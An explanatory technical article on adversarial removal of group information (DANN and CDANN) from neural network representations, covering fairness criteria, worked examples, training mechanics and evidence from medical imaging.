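# Adversarial removal of group information from learned representations (DANN and CDANN): effects on fairness and accuracy

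## Groups, representations and the measures of fairness

Adversarial removal of group information trains a neural network to make predictions about people without revealing in its internal state which group each person belongs to. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, race or age band, is called the sensitive attribute, or A. The best-known form is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). A second network, the adversary, learns to predict A from the first network's internal state, while the first learns to make the adversary fail. A conditional variant, CDANN, hides the group only among people with the same outcome. Fairness researchers adopted both methods in the hope that a model with no information about groups would serve all groups equally well. Much of the evidence on whether it does comes from medical imaging, where an error can mean a missed diagnosis.

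### What a chest X-ray classifier encodes

A neural network can estimate from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have an enlarged heart. The input, X, is a grid of pixel brightnesses. The encoder, g, is a series of layers that turns this grid into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. This vector is the representation, Z = g(X), and training adjusts the encoder until Z contains the information needed for the prediction. A small final part of the network, the prediction head h, turns Z into a risk score between 0 and 1, R = h(Z). If the hospital needs a yes or a no, it sets a threshold, and every patient whose score reaches it gets a positive prediction, Ŷ = 1. The true outcome, Y, is 1 for patients who have the condition and 0 for those who do not.

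Neither the encoder nor the head receives A in this set-up, but other features can still reveal it. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of web browsing. When the chapter was written, visiting pinterest.com was only slightly correlated with being female, but a browsing history contains many such weak signals, and together they reveal gender fairly accurately. If a classifier would have benefited from the attribute, training will usually recover it from signals like these.

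To find out whether a representation carries A, researchers freeze the trained encoder, discard the head and train a fresh classifier to predict A from Z alone. This classifier is a probe, and decodability is the measure of how well probes do. The usual unit is the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one:

AUROC = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0)

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a probe, the "positive cases" are the members of one group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, count a model as encoding A whenever probes perform better than chance. They add that decodability depends on the dataset as well as the model.

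Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) ran such a probe in *Reading Race*. They trained a network only to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They then removed its last layer, froze the rest and trained a new last layer to predict the patient's self-reported race. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), the same team's published paper, set off much of the medical work on this subject. The team concentrated on networks trained directly to predict race, which shows what the images contain rather than what a disease classifier keeps. Radiologists generally regard this task as impossible, but the networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The ability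 also carried over between hospitals, with a network trained on MIMIC-CXR identifying Black patients at Emory University's hospital with an AUROC of 0.98.

The team looked for a simple explanation but found none. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, disease labels alone with 0.61 at best, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with about 0.65. In most cases, one ninth of the image predicted race nearly as well as the whole. However, training on a dataset with an equal distribution of disease lowered the AUROC to 0.75, which is less consistent with the other results. The findings may also not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well. The race predictions transferred poorly between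 institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders.

Gichoya and colleagues were alarmed that a model might use the racial information it encodes. If a diagnostic network relied on race and misclassified Black patients as a result, the supervising radiologist, who cannot tell race from the image, would have no way to notice. They also wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their evidence does not show this, because a model can encode an attribute without using it. They based the claim on their own finding combined with earlier reports of unequal performance, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities themselves. They also doubted that the racial information could be removed, because it survived any reasonable amount of blurring, noise or masking. Those methods change the image, however, whereas adversarial training acts on the representation.

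### Lose the group, keep the rest

The idea of cleaning the representation is older than the finding about race. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, wanted a representation that would "lose any information that can identify whether the person belongs to the protected subgroup" and would retain as much other information as possible. Their method used no adversary. It assigned each person, with certain probabilities, to a set of prototypes, and it minimised a weighted sum of three quantities:

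- the difference between the groups in their average assignment to each prototype,
- the error in reconstructing a person's original data from the prototypes,
- the error in predicting the outcome.

Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial party to build the representation and a vendor to then build any classifier it liked on top. Because the two groups look alike in the representation, the vendor's average predictions for them are also similar. DANN keeps the first and third of these aims and uses the adversary to detect differences between groups.

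Removing information about the group A conflicts with keeping information that predicts the outcome Y whenever A and Y are related. If a disease is more common in one group, some of the information that identifies the group also helps predict the disease, so no encoder can remove all the group information without losing some of what predicts the disease. How much this matters depends on the definition of fairness.

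### Three criteria and a worked example

Take two groups of 1,000 people each. In group 1, 200 people have the disease; in group 2, 600 do. The share of a group that has the outcome is its base rate:

πₐ = P(Y = 1 | A = a)

The base rates are 20 and 60 percent. For any performance measure m, the subgroup gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' values, |m₁ − m₂|. In medical work, m is often the false negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a), the share of ill people in group a whom the model misses.

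Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

This formula leaves out the true outcome, which is the source of the standard complaint about it. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, yet the carelessly chosen recruits build a poor record for their group.

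Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds instead. It compares like with like, the ill with the ill and the healthy with the healthy:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 1 and y = 0

The formula requires groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of ill people whom the model flags) when y = 1, and the same false positive rate (the share of healthy people whom it flags) when y = 0.

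Calibration within groups concerns the score itself. Among people in any group who receive a risk of 30 percent, 30 percent should have the disease, and likewise at every other value:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a risk score is not calibrated within each group, a doctor has a reason to treat two patients with the same score differently according to their group.

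Suppose now that a predictor is perfect: it gives a score of 1 to everyone who has the disease and 0 to everyone else.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | Base rates 20% and 60% |
| Positive predictions | 200 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | Demographic parity fails by 40 points |
| True positive rate | 200 of 200 | 600 of 600 | Equal |
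| False positive rate | 0 of 800 | 0 of 400 | Equal, so equalized odds holds |
| Ill among those scored 1 | 100% | 100% | Calibrated |
| Ill among those scored 0 | 0% | 0% | Calibrated |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | No gap |

When base rates differ between groups, a predictor that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity by exactly that difference, though it always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues made this violation a main argument against demographic parity.

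### Why the criteria conflict

Real predictors make mistakes, so the three criteria are generally mutually exclusive when base rates differ between groups. The example shows why, provided each criterion applies to the score at every possible threshold.

The first conflict is between demographic parity and calibration. The average of a calibrated score within a group equals the group's base rate, so the averages here must be 0.2 and 0.6. Demographic parity at every threshold would require these averages to be equal.

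Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds, so both groups have the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f. It flags a fraction 0.2t + 0.8f of group 1, where 20% of people are ill, and 0.6t + 0.4f of group 2, where 60% are ill. Demographic parity requires these fractions to be equal, which happens only if t = f. The model then flags ill and healthy people equally often, so it is useless for diagnosis.

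Equalized odds and calibration generally conflict. Suppose 20% of one group and 60% of the other are ill, and that in both groups ill people have an average score of u and healthy people an average score of v. Calibration then requires 0.2u + 0.8v = 0.2 and 0.6u + 0.4v = 0.6. The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that calibration and these equal averages can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and can nearly hold together only if one of those two conditions nearly holds.

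Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a related conflict for yes-or-no decisions. Writing PPV for the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, she showed that

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in both groups of the example, three quarters of positive predictions are correct and the model misses 20 percent of the people who are ill. The false positive rate must then be about 7 percent in group 1 and 40 percent in group 2. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool for scoring criminal defendants, using data in which 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended.

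These results do not rule out a calibrated model with equal error rates. Petersen (2022), in *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, constructs a counterexample with two groups of 50, in which 40 and 10 people have the outcome. The classifier flags all of them, plus one in five of the others, so both error rates are equal across the groups. Flagged people get a score of 40/42 in the first group and 10/18 in the second, which is calibrated. The average score of people with the outcome still differs, at 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, study how to design calibrated scores that lead to decisions with equal error rates, and note that these decisions will generally differ from the most accurate ones. DANN and CDANN offer less flexibility, because they act on the representation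 and therefore on the score at every threshold.

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average prediction error and has no fairness term, but it tends to satisfy only one of the three criteria, calibration. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that, under reasonable conditions, as a score approaches the best possible score, it becomes better calibrated within groups but violates the other two criteria more. Barocas and colleagues add the condition that the classifier must be able to detect group membership, which adversarial training tries to prevent.

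### Three goals under one name

Researchers remove group information for different reasons, and *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) sorts the literature by goal. The original goal was to equalize rates across groups, either of positive predictions, as in Zemel and colleagues' work, or of correct predictions, as in equalized odds. A model can achieve this by levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group or for everyone. Levelling down may be defensible in some settings, but it is hard to justify in diagnosis.

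Medical researchers have therefore mostly moved to a different goal, the best possible performance for each group on new patients from the same population as the training data. Under this goal, equality between groups has no value in itself, and a method succeeds if it gives the worst-served group better predictions than standard training would.

The remaining goal is to perform well on data without the training set's bias. Suppose the base rate in group 2 was 60 percent only because one hospital received the group's sickest members. Group membership would then be a shortcut, a feature whose correlation with the outcome in the training data need not hold elsewhere. A model that relied on it would do well on that hospital's patients but overestimate the risk of group 2 everywhere else. Jones and colleagues complain that researchers often don't state which of these goals they are pursuing,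 and often test methods built for equal rates in experiments that measure one of the other two.

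## How DANN trains a representation to hide group membership

DANN was originally designed to adapt networks to new kinds of data, not to make them fairer. A network trained on one kind of data, the source domain, often does badly on a related kind, the target domain, and labelling target examples is expensive. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, proposed training on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together, while preventing the network's features from revealing which domain an example came from. In one test, the source was a standard set of handwritten digits, and the target was digits from the same set blended into patches of colour photographs. A network trained only on the plain digits classified 57 percent of the blended ones correctly. Hiding the domain raised this to 81 percent, while a network trained on labelled target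 images reached 99 percent. The method brought no improvement when the source was the plain digits and the target was photographs of house numbers, but with computer-generated numbers as the source, it raised accuracy on the same photographs from 87 to 90 percent.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, gave the method its name and tied it to an existing theorem about learning across domains. Apart from terms that shrink as the samples grow, the theorem bounds the error on the target by the sum of three quantities:

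- the error on the source,
- a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart,
- the combined error, on both domains, of the best single classifier.

Adversarial training makes the domains harder to tell apart. This helps only if some single classifier can do well on both.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced domains with protected groups and aimed for demographic parity. They tested the idea on census records, predicting income without revealing sex, and on hospital records, predicting readmission without revealing race. Their method balanced accuracy and parity better than the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues at most of the settings they tried. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, then used Ganin and Lempitsky's own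 training procedure for the same purpose.

In domain adaptation, the target domain has no labels, and hiding the domain is meant to improve predictions there. In most fairness problems, every group has labelled examples, so standard training can already learn from all of them. Hiding the group must therefore be justified mainly by its effect on the predictions.

### The objective and one training step

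DANN adds an adversary q to the encoder g and the prediction head h. The adversary uses Z to compute a probability for each group. The outcome loss L_Y is the average of −log(probability assigned to the true outcome), and the adversary's loss L_A is the average of −log(probability assigned to the true group). Both are cross-entropies, which are low when a network assigns high probability to the true outcome or group.

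The encoder and head minimise L_Y − λL_A

The adversary minimises L_A

The adversary weight λ sets how much hiding A matters relative to predicting Y. At λ = 0, the encoder and head are trained as usual. The head does not affect L_A, so it learns only to predict Y, while the encoder is trained both to help predict Y and to hide A. The goal of training is a point where neither the adversary nor the encoder and head together can improve by changing their own weights.

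Networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, and each step moves the weight a little in the opposite direction. One DANN step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of people with known X, Y and A.
2. Compute Z with the encoder, then the risk score with the head and the group probabilities with the adversary.
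3. Compute L_Y and L_A.
4. Work backwards from L_Y through the head, and from L_A through the adversary, to obtain the gradients for their weights.
5. Multiply the gradient that leaves the adversary by −λ, add it to the gradient that leaves the head, and pass the sum back through the encoder.
6. Update all the weights.

Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes Z to the adversary unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. It has no weights of its own, and standard software can train the whole system as if it were an ordinary network. Without the sign change, the encoder would learn to improve the adversary's predictions, and Z would reveal more about the group.

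Early in training the adversary is little better than guessing, so its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore increased λ from 0 to 1 during training:

λ(p) = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

Here p is the fraction of training completed. The value of λ is 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. Ganin and colleagues did not tune this schedule, and they applied it only to the encoder. They kept the adversary's learning at full strength throughout so that it trained as fast as the head. Later users have tried values of λ much larger than 1.

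### One update with numbers

A simple example is an encoder with only two weights, both starting at 1. The first, w₁, multiplies a disease cue x₁, such as heart width on an X-ray. The second, w₂, multiplies a group cue x₂, such as a feature of body build more common in group 2. The representation is the pair z₁ = w₁x₁ and z₂ = w₂x₂.

The disease is more common in group 2, as in the earlier example with base rates of 20 and 60 percent, so each cue carries some information about both the disease and the group. Suppose the head and the adversary have already learned this:

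Risk of disease = σ(z₁ + 0.5z₂)

Probability of group 2 = σ(0.5z₁ + z₂)

The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose a patient from group 2 has the disease and shows both cues, so x₁ = x₂ = 1. Both networks compute σ(1.5) = 0.818, which is 0.182 below the correct answer of 1. For a cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to an encoder weight is the product of the error (here −0.182), the coefficient on the part of Z that the weight feeds into, and the cue. The table uses λ = 1 and a step size of 1, which is far larger than a step size used in real training.

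| | Disease cue, w₁ | Group cue, w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the outcome loss | −0.182 | −0.091 |
| Gradient of the adversary's loss | −0.091 | −0.182 |
| The adversary's gradient after reversal | +0.091 | +0.182 |
| Total gradient for the encoder | −0.091 | +0.091 |
| New weight under DANN | 1.091 | 0.909 |
| New weight under standard training | 1.182 | 1.091 |

Standard training would have strengthened both cues, because both help to predict this patient's disease. DANN strengthens the disease cue half as much as standard training would, and weakens the group cue. If λ were below 0.5, the group cue would still gain weight. If λ were above 2, the disease cue would also lose weight, because it helps the adversary.

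The group cue disappears from Z only when w₂ reaches zero. If w₂ falls to 0.909, the adversary can still recover the cue by increasing its coefficient on z₂, and both of its coefficients do rise by 0.182 in this same step. Even when w₂ is zero, z₁ contains some information about the group, because the disease cue is more common in group 2.

### What a perfect adversary measures

The adversary's loss has a precise meaning when the adversary is as good as possible. For a fixed encoder, the expected loss splits into two parts:

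L_A = H(A|Z) + (average divergence of q from the true group probabilities given Z)

The first part, H(A|Z), is the uncertainty about the group that remains once Z is known. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the adversary outputs the true probabilities P(A|Z). As *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) shows for two groups, these probabilities are therefore the best possible adversary, and its loss is

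min L_A = H(A|Z) = H(A) − I(Z;A)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the group before anyone looks at Z, which is 1 bit for two groups of equal size. The mutual information, I(Z;A), is how much Z reduces that uncertainty. The encoder cannot change H(A), so it can increase a perfect adversary's loss only by reducing I(Z;A). Against such an adversary, DANN minimises L_Y + λI(Z;A), apart from a constant. DANN's target is marginal invariance, which means that Z is independent of A and so has the same distribution in every group. I(Z;A) is zero exactly when this holds.

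In the example with two groups of 1,000, suppose the encoder passed on only a perfect diagnosis, so that Z = Y. Group 2 contains three quarters of the ill people and one third of the healthy people. The best adversary would then have a loss of about 0.88 bits instead of 1, so the diagnosis alone carries about 0.12 bits of information about the group. DANN penalises even this representation, and this penalty is why it reduces accuracy when base rates differ.

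In practice, the adversary is weaker than the optimal one, so its loss is higher than H(A|Z) and the representation seems to contain less group information than it does. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) derives the adversarial loss from the same identity and attributes part of the method's error to this gap between the trained and optimal adversaries. It suggests training the adversary for longer than seems necessary. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that an encoder that beats a weak adversary may still leave information that a stronger probe can find.

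### Demographic parity for any later user

If Z has the same distribution in both groups, so does anything computed from Z alone. For every head h and every threshold t,

P(h(Z) ≥ t | A = 1) = P(h(Z) ≥ t | A = 2)

This is demographic parity. The proof holds for any head, regardless of the outcome it predicts or the intentions of the person who trained it. The method therefore appealed to people who wanted to share representations with users they did not know. But the result fails if a user combines Z with other data that reveal the group, such as postcodes.

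*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) developed this case under the name LAFTR. Its set-up resembles that of Zemel and colleagues, but has two kinds of vendor, one that cares only about accuracy and one that wants to discriminate. In training, the head stands in for the first vendor and the adversary for the second. If the vendor that wants to discriminate cannot do so, the one that cares only about accuracy cannot do so by accident.

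They also proved a version of the guarantee for representations that still contain some group information. An adversary's score is the share of group 1 it identifies correctly, plus the same share for group 2, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. No yes-or-no classifier built on Z can have a demographic parity gap larger than the best adversary's score. If the best adversary identifies 60 percent of group 1 and 70 percent of group 2, the gap cannot exceed 30 percentage points.

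Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to 50 percent of group 2 and 20 percent of group 1. An adversary can copy the classifier, guessing group 2 when the prediction is positive and group 1 otherwise. It then correctly identifies 50 percent of group 2 and 80 percent of group 1, which gives a score of 0.3, equal to the classifier's parity gap. The best adversary does at least as well as this copy, so its score is at least the parity gap.

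However, the theorem applies to the best possible adversary, which training may not find. A low adversary score during training therefore guarantees nothing by itself. The adversary should at least be able to represent every classifier that a later user might build, a condition that Ganin and colleagues also needed for their bound. Like demographic parity, the theorem does not account for whether predictions are correct. Madras and colleagues proved a corresponding bound for equalized odds, in which the adversary also receives the true outcome.

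### Placing the adversary on the prediction

The adversary can take the model's prediction as its only input, instead of Z, as in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018). By the same entropy argument, if the best possible adversary cannot get its loss below H(A), the prediction is independent of A and demographic parity holds. The network's inner layers can still encode the group, as long as the prediction does not reveal it.

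An example on artificial data shows that hiding the group can be very different from erasing it. The inputs were the group r, coded 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u that was on average one unit higher in group 1 than in group 0. Standard training produced a score based on roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. With the adversary, the score became roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The model still used the group, subtracting r to cancel the difference in u. Anyone with access to the inputs to this calculation could have recovered the group immediately.

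Before subtracting the adversary's gradient, Zhang and colleagues also remove the outcome gradient's component along it, so that learning to predict the outcome cannot also help the adversary. With the gradients in the table above, this would change the outcome gradient on the group cue from −0.091 to +0.055, so the step would weaken the group cue even before the reversed gradient had any effect.

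One test of the method used the census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The adversary also received the true income bracket, so training aimed for equalized odds, meaning equal false positive and false negative rates for women and men. Both rates became nearly equal, and accuracy fell only from 86.0 to 84.5 percent.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
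|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The false negative rates converged, almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. The rate for women improved by only 0.3 points. This is levelling down, and the small fall in overall accuracy does not show it.

An adversary on the prediction protects only that prediction, not the predictions of a new head trained on the same representation. Madras and colleagues note that an optimal adversary of this kind amounts to adding the parity or equalized-odds gap to the loss as a penalty. They tested the effect on new heads using insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over or under 70 as the sensitive attribute. They trained encoders with an index of mortality risk as the original outcome, froze them, and then trained ordinary classifiers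 on top to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for each of ten groups of conditions.

LAFTR, with its adversary on Z, gave the smallest violation of equalized odds on seven of the ten tasks. Its violation was on average about 20 percent smaller than that of a classifier trained directly on the data, though it made slightly more errors than the other methods. The encoder trained with an adversary on the prediction did about as well as one trained with a simple fairness penalty, which on average made new tasks no fairer than using no fairness method. The result supports placing the adversary on Z when later uses are unknown, though it comes from a single dataset. It also required changing the objective so that LAFTR's encoder preserved enough information to reconstruct the original data. Otherwise, the adversary would have removed any information not needed to predict the original outcome.

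### Group labels and small groups

Training DANN requires people's group labels, because the adversary learns to predict them. After training, the adversary is discarded and the encoder receives only X, so the labels are no longer needed. This is useful where asking for race or age at the point of use is illegal or impractical. Some variants still need the labels after training. In LAFTR's experiments, for example, the encoder also received A as an input.

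Only some of the people in the training data need group labels. Beutel and colleagues trained the head on all their census data but the adversary on a labelled subset. In most cases, 500 people, or 1.5 percent of the training data, were enough to markedly affect the fairness measures. They also found that an adversary trained only on people with one outcome hides the group only among those people, an idea that CDANN builds on.

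*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient reversal in a network that makes predictions about a new table from labelled example rows, without further training. The user marks which column is sensitive in the example rows, and the model never receives that column for the people it scores. On 120 tasks built from US census surveys and 12 others, the fairness measures improved by 32 to 75 percent over the strongest ordinary model of this type, while accuracy fell by 2 to 11 percent.

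Small groups cause a separate difficulty because the adversary's loss is an average over people, so a group that makes up 5 percent of the data contributes only 5 percent of the terms. Madras and colleagues construct an example with groups of 95 and 5 percent and a representation of a single bit. The bit is 1 for about 3 percent of the large group and 40 percent of the small one, a difference of 37 points. Yet the most accurate adversary always predicts the large group, because that group is the majority even among people whose bit is 1. Its yes-or-no predictions are therefore the same for both groups. Its probabilities still differ, so a cross-entropy loss gives the encoder a weak signal.

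The remedy is to weight each group equally in the adversary's loss or to draw equal numbers from each group. Beutel and colleagues, whose data were 67 percent male, compared an adversary trained on a balanced sample with one trained on a sample that kept the original proportions. The balanced sample improved every fairness measure more and gave much more consistent results across runs, but it also reduced accuracy more, as one would expect from a stronger adversary.

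When there are several sensitive attributes, each can have its own adversary. In *FAST-CAD*, Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this for age, sex and posture in a system that diagnoses strokes from video and sound. They also gave extra weight in training to whichever group had the highest error. They report that the fairness gap fell by 63 percent, but this figure is for the combined methods, and the patients were computer-generated.

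### Keeping the two networks in balance

Training two networks against each other is less stable than training one. According to Edwards and Storkey, the encoder receives only weak gradients if the adversary is too good, and uninformative ones if the adversary is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above about 90 percent and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60 percent, which sometimes helped.

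The encoder and adversary can also cycle without removing any group information. In the two-weight example, suppose the adversary has learned that a high z₂ means group 2. The encoder can make w₂ negative, so that a high z₂ now means group 1. The adversary's loss rises, but Z contains exactly as much information about the group as before. The adversary then reverses its own coefficient, and the cycle can repeat. *Optimal Obfuscation Mechanisms via Machine Learning* (2019) traces this problem to the cross-entropy loss. Swapping the groups' labels increases that loss until the adversary adjusts, but it doesn't change the mutual information.

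One possible solution is to reward the encoder for making the adversary uncertain, which swapping labels does not do. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) trains the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, which prevented leakage better than the usual objective on several datasets. Zhang and colleagues, who called adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", kept the usual loss but increased the adversary's weight and reduced the predictor's step size during training. Before this change, their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted. In *FairREAD* (2024), a medical imaging paper, Gao, Hao and Zhou still describe adversarial training as unstable and difficult to converge.

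### Choosing λ

No value of λ is right for every dataset. Edwards and Storkey found that the parity gap on the census data fell roughly linearly as they increased the adversary's share of the objective, but beyond a certain point more weight had little effect. Kenfack and colleagues trained versions with λ from 0.1 to 25 to offer a range of trade-offs.

A rule for choosing among such versions has to set how much weight fairness gets relative to accuracy. Choosing by validation accuracy alone will tend to favour a λ close to zero, since the adversary's term competes with prediction. Edwards and Storkey chose the model with the highest value of accuracy minus t times the parity gap, and reported results for t from 0 to 3. Madras and colleagues saved each encoder every 50 passes through the data, trained seven classifiers on each saved version, and kept the version with the lowest median sum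 of error and unfairness. Ganin and Lempitsky had suggested looking for a low error on the source domain together with a high error for the adversary. This is a riskier test of fairness, because a weak adversary also has a high error.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for predicting in new domains is incomplete without a rule for selecting models. In *SAND-mask* (2021), which uses that paper's testbed, DANN's average accuracy over seven datasets was 66.1 percent when models were selected using held-out data from the training domains and 67.7 percent when they were selected using data from the test domain. On one of the datasets, the figures were 51.5 and 57.0 percent. Data from the test domain are usually unavailable in practice, so selecting models with them tends to overstate how accurate the method would be.

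## How CDANN hides group membership within each outcome class

In the example with two groups of 1,000 and base rates of 20 and 60 percent, DANN penalises even a perfect diagnosis, because the diagnosis itself reveals something about the group. CDANN avoids this by comparing like with like. Its adversary has to tell ill people in group 1 from ill people in group 2, and healthy people in group 1 from healthy people in group 2. The target is class-conditional invariance:

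P(Z | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Z | Y = y, A = 2), for y = 1 and y = 0

A perfect diagnosis meets this target, because all ill people have the same Z whatever their group, and so do all healthy people.

### A separate adversary for each outcome

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) designed the method in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* for domains rather than protected groups. They wanted to train an image classifier on several kinds of images and use it on a new kind. Earlier methods hid the domain from the representation as a whole, assuming that the relation between image and class, P(Y|X), is the same in every domain. Li and colleagues doubted this for images. They reasoned that an object's class causes the features of its image, so P(Y|X) usually changes when the images do. They also argued that an encoder should not try to correct for differences in how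 common the classes are, since this can remove useful information. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, a separate 2018 paper by several of the same researchers, also proposed hiding the domain within each class.

In fairness work, groups take the place of domains. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, for instance, used CDANN in this way to hide age, race and sex in medical images. As *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes the original design, the number of classifiers on top of the encoder is the number of outcome classes plus two. A yes-or-no diagnosis therefore needs four:

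- the prediction head,
- an adversary that predicts A among ill people,
- an adversary that predicts A among healthy people,
- an adversary that predicts A among everyone, with each person reweighted.

The weight of a person in group a with outcome y is

β = 1 / (2 × P(Y = y | A = a))

where 2 is the number of outcome classes. In the example, ill people in group 1 get a weight of 2.5 and healthy people 0.625, while in group 2 the weights are 0.83 and 1.25. Each of the four combinations of group and outcome then counts as 500 people. The disease is equally common in both groups after this reweighting, so a perfect diagnosis no longer helps the adversary.

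Li and colleagues added the reweighted adversary, which learns from everyone, because an adversary trained on a small class can overfit, learning the quirks of a few people instead of a general difference. However, the reweighted adversary could not replace the other two. Suppose an encoder outputs 1 for ill people and 0 for healthy people in group 1, and the reverse in group 2. After reweighting, half of each group has a 1, so the reweighted adversary does no better than chance, while the other two identify the group every time.

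CDANN uses the same training step as DANN, including the gradient reversal layer, but replaces the loss L_A. Each person's Z goes to the adversary for that person's outcome and to the reweighted adversary. CDANN averages each adversary's loss within each group, so that small groups count as much as large ones, and adds up the results to get the new loss. Li and colleagues prove that, against a perfect adversary, this loss is highest exactly when Z has the same distribution in every group. With two groups, the adversary can then do no better than to give each group a probability of one half.

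CDANN was tested on rotated digits, on four collections of photographs and on four styles of image, each time on one domain after training on the other three. It was more accurate than marginal alignment in 11 of the 12 tests, and by about 1.2 percentage points on average across all 12. On digits rotated by 90 degrees, accuracy was 79.6 percent with standard training, 83.0 percent with marginal alignment and 84.0 percent with CDANN. These gains are modest and concern accuracy in new domains rather than gaps between groups. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later compared nine methods, including DANN and CDANN, on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented standard training already achieved state-of-the-art accuracy.

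### A single adversary that receives the outcome

A single adversary can do the same job if it receives the true outcome Y along with Z, as the adversaries of Zhang and colleagues and of Madras and colleagues did when they aimed for equalized odds. The entropy argument from the previous section then becomes

min L_A = H(A|Z,Y) = H(A|Y) − I(Z;A|Y)

The encoder cannot change H(A|Y), so it can only reduce I(Z;A|Y), the information that Z adds about the group once the outcome is known. This quantity is zero exactly when class-conditional invariance holds.

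In the example, H(A|Y) is 0.88 bits, which is also the loss of DANN's best adversary when Z is a perfect diagnosis. Under CDANN, this is the highest loss the best adversary can have, so the encoder cannot raise it by making the diagnosis worse.

If the disease is rare, ill people contribute few terms to the adversary's loss, so training does little to make the encoder hide the group among them. Implementations can correct for this by weighting the classes. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) uses one adversary and weights each image's loss according to how common its class is. It also alternates between updating the adversary and the main network, and penalises large gradients in the adversary's loss.

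Weighting the outcome classes equally across the whole dataset can't replace giving the adversary the outcome. If ill and healthy people each counted for half of the example's data, 27 percent of group 1 and 69 percent of group 2 would still be ill, so a diagnosis would still give information about the group. If the adversary doesn't receive the outcome, the weights have to balance the classes within each group, as Li and colleagues' weights do.

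### CDAN and CFair

CDAN has a similar name to CDANN but a different goal. In *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2018), the adversary receives the features combined with the classifier's predicted class probabilities instead of the true labels. This suits domain adaptation, where the target domain has no labels. The combined input lets the adversary detect differences between domains in how features and predictions vary together.

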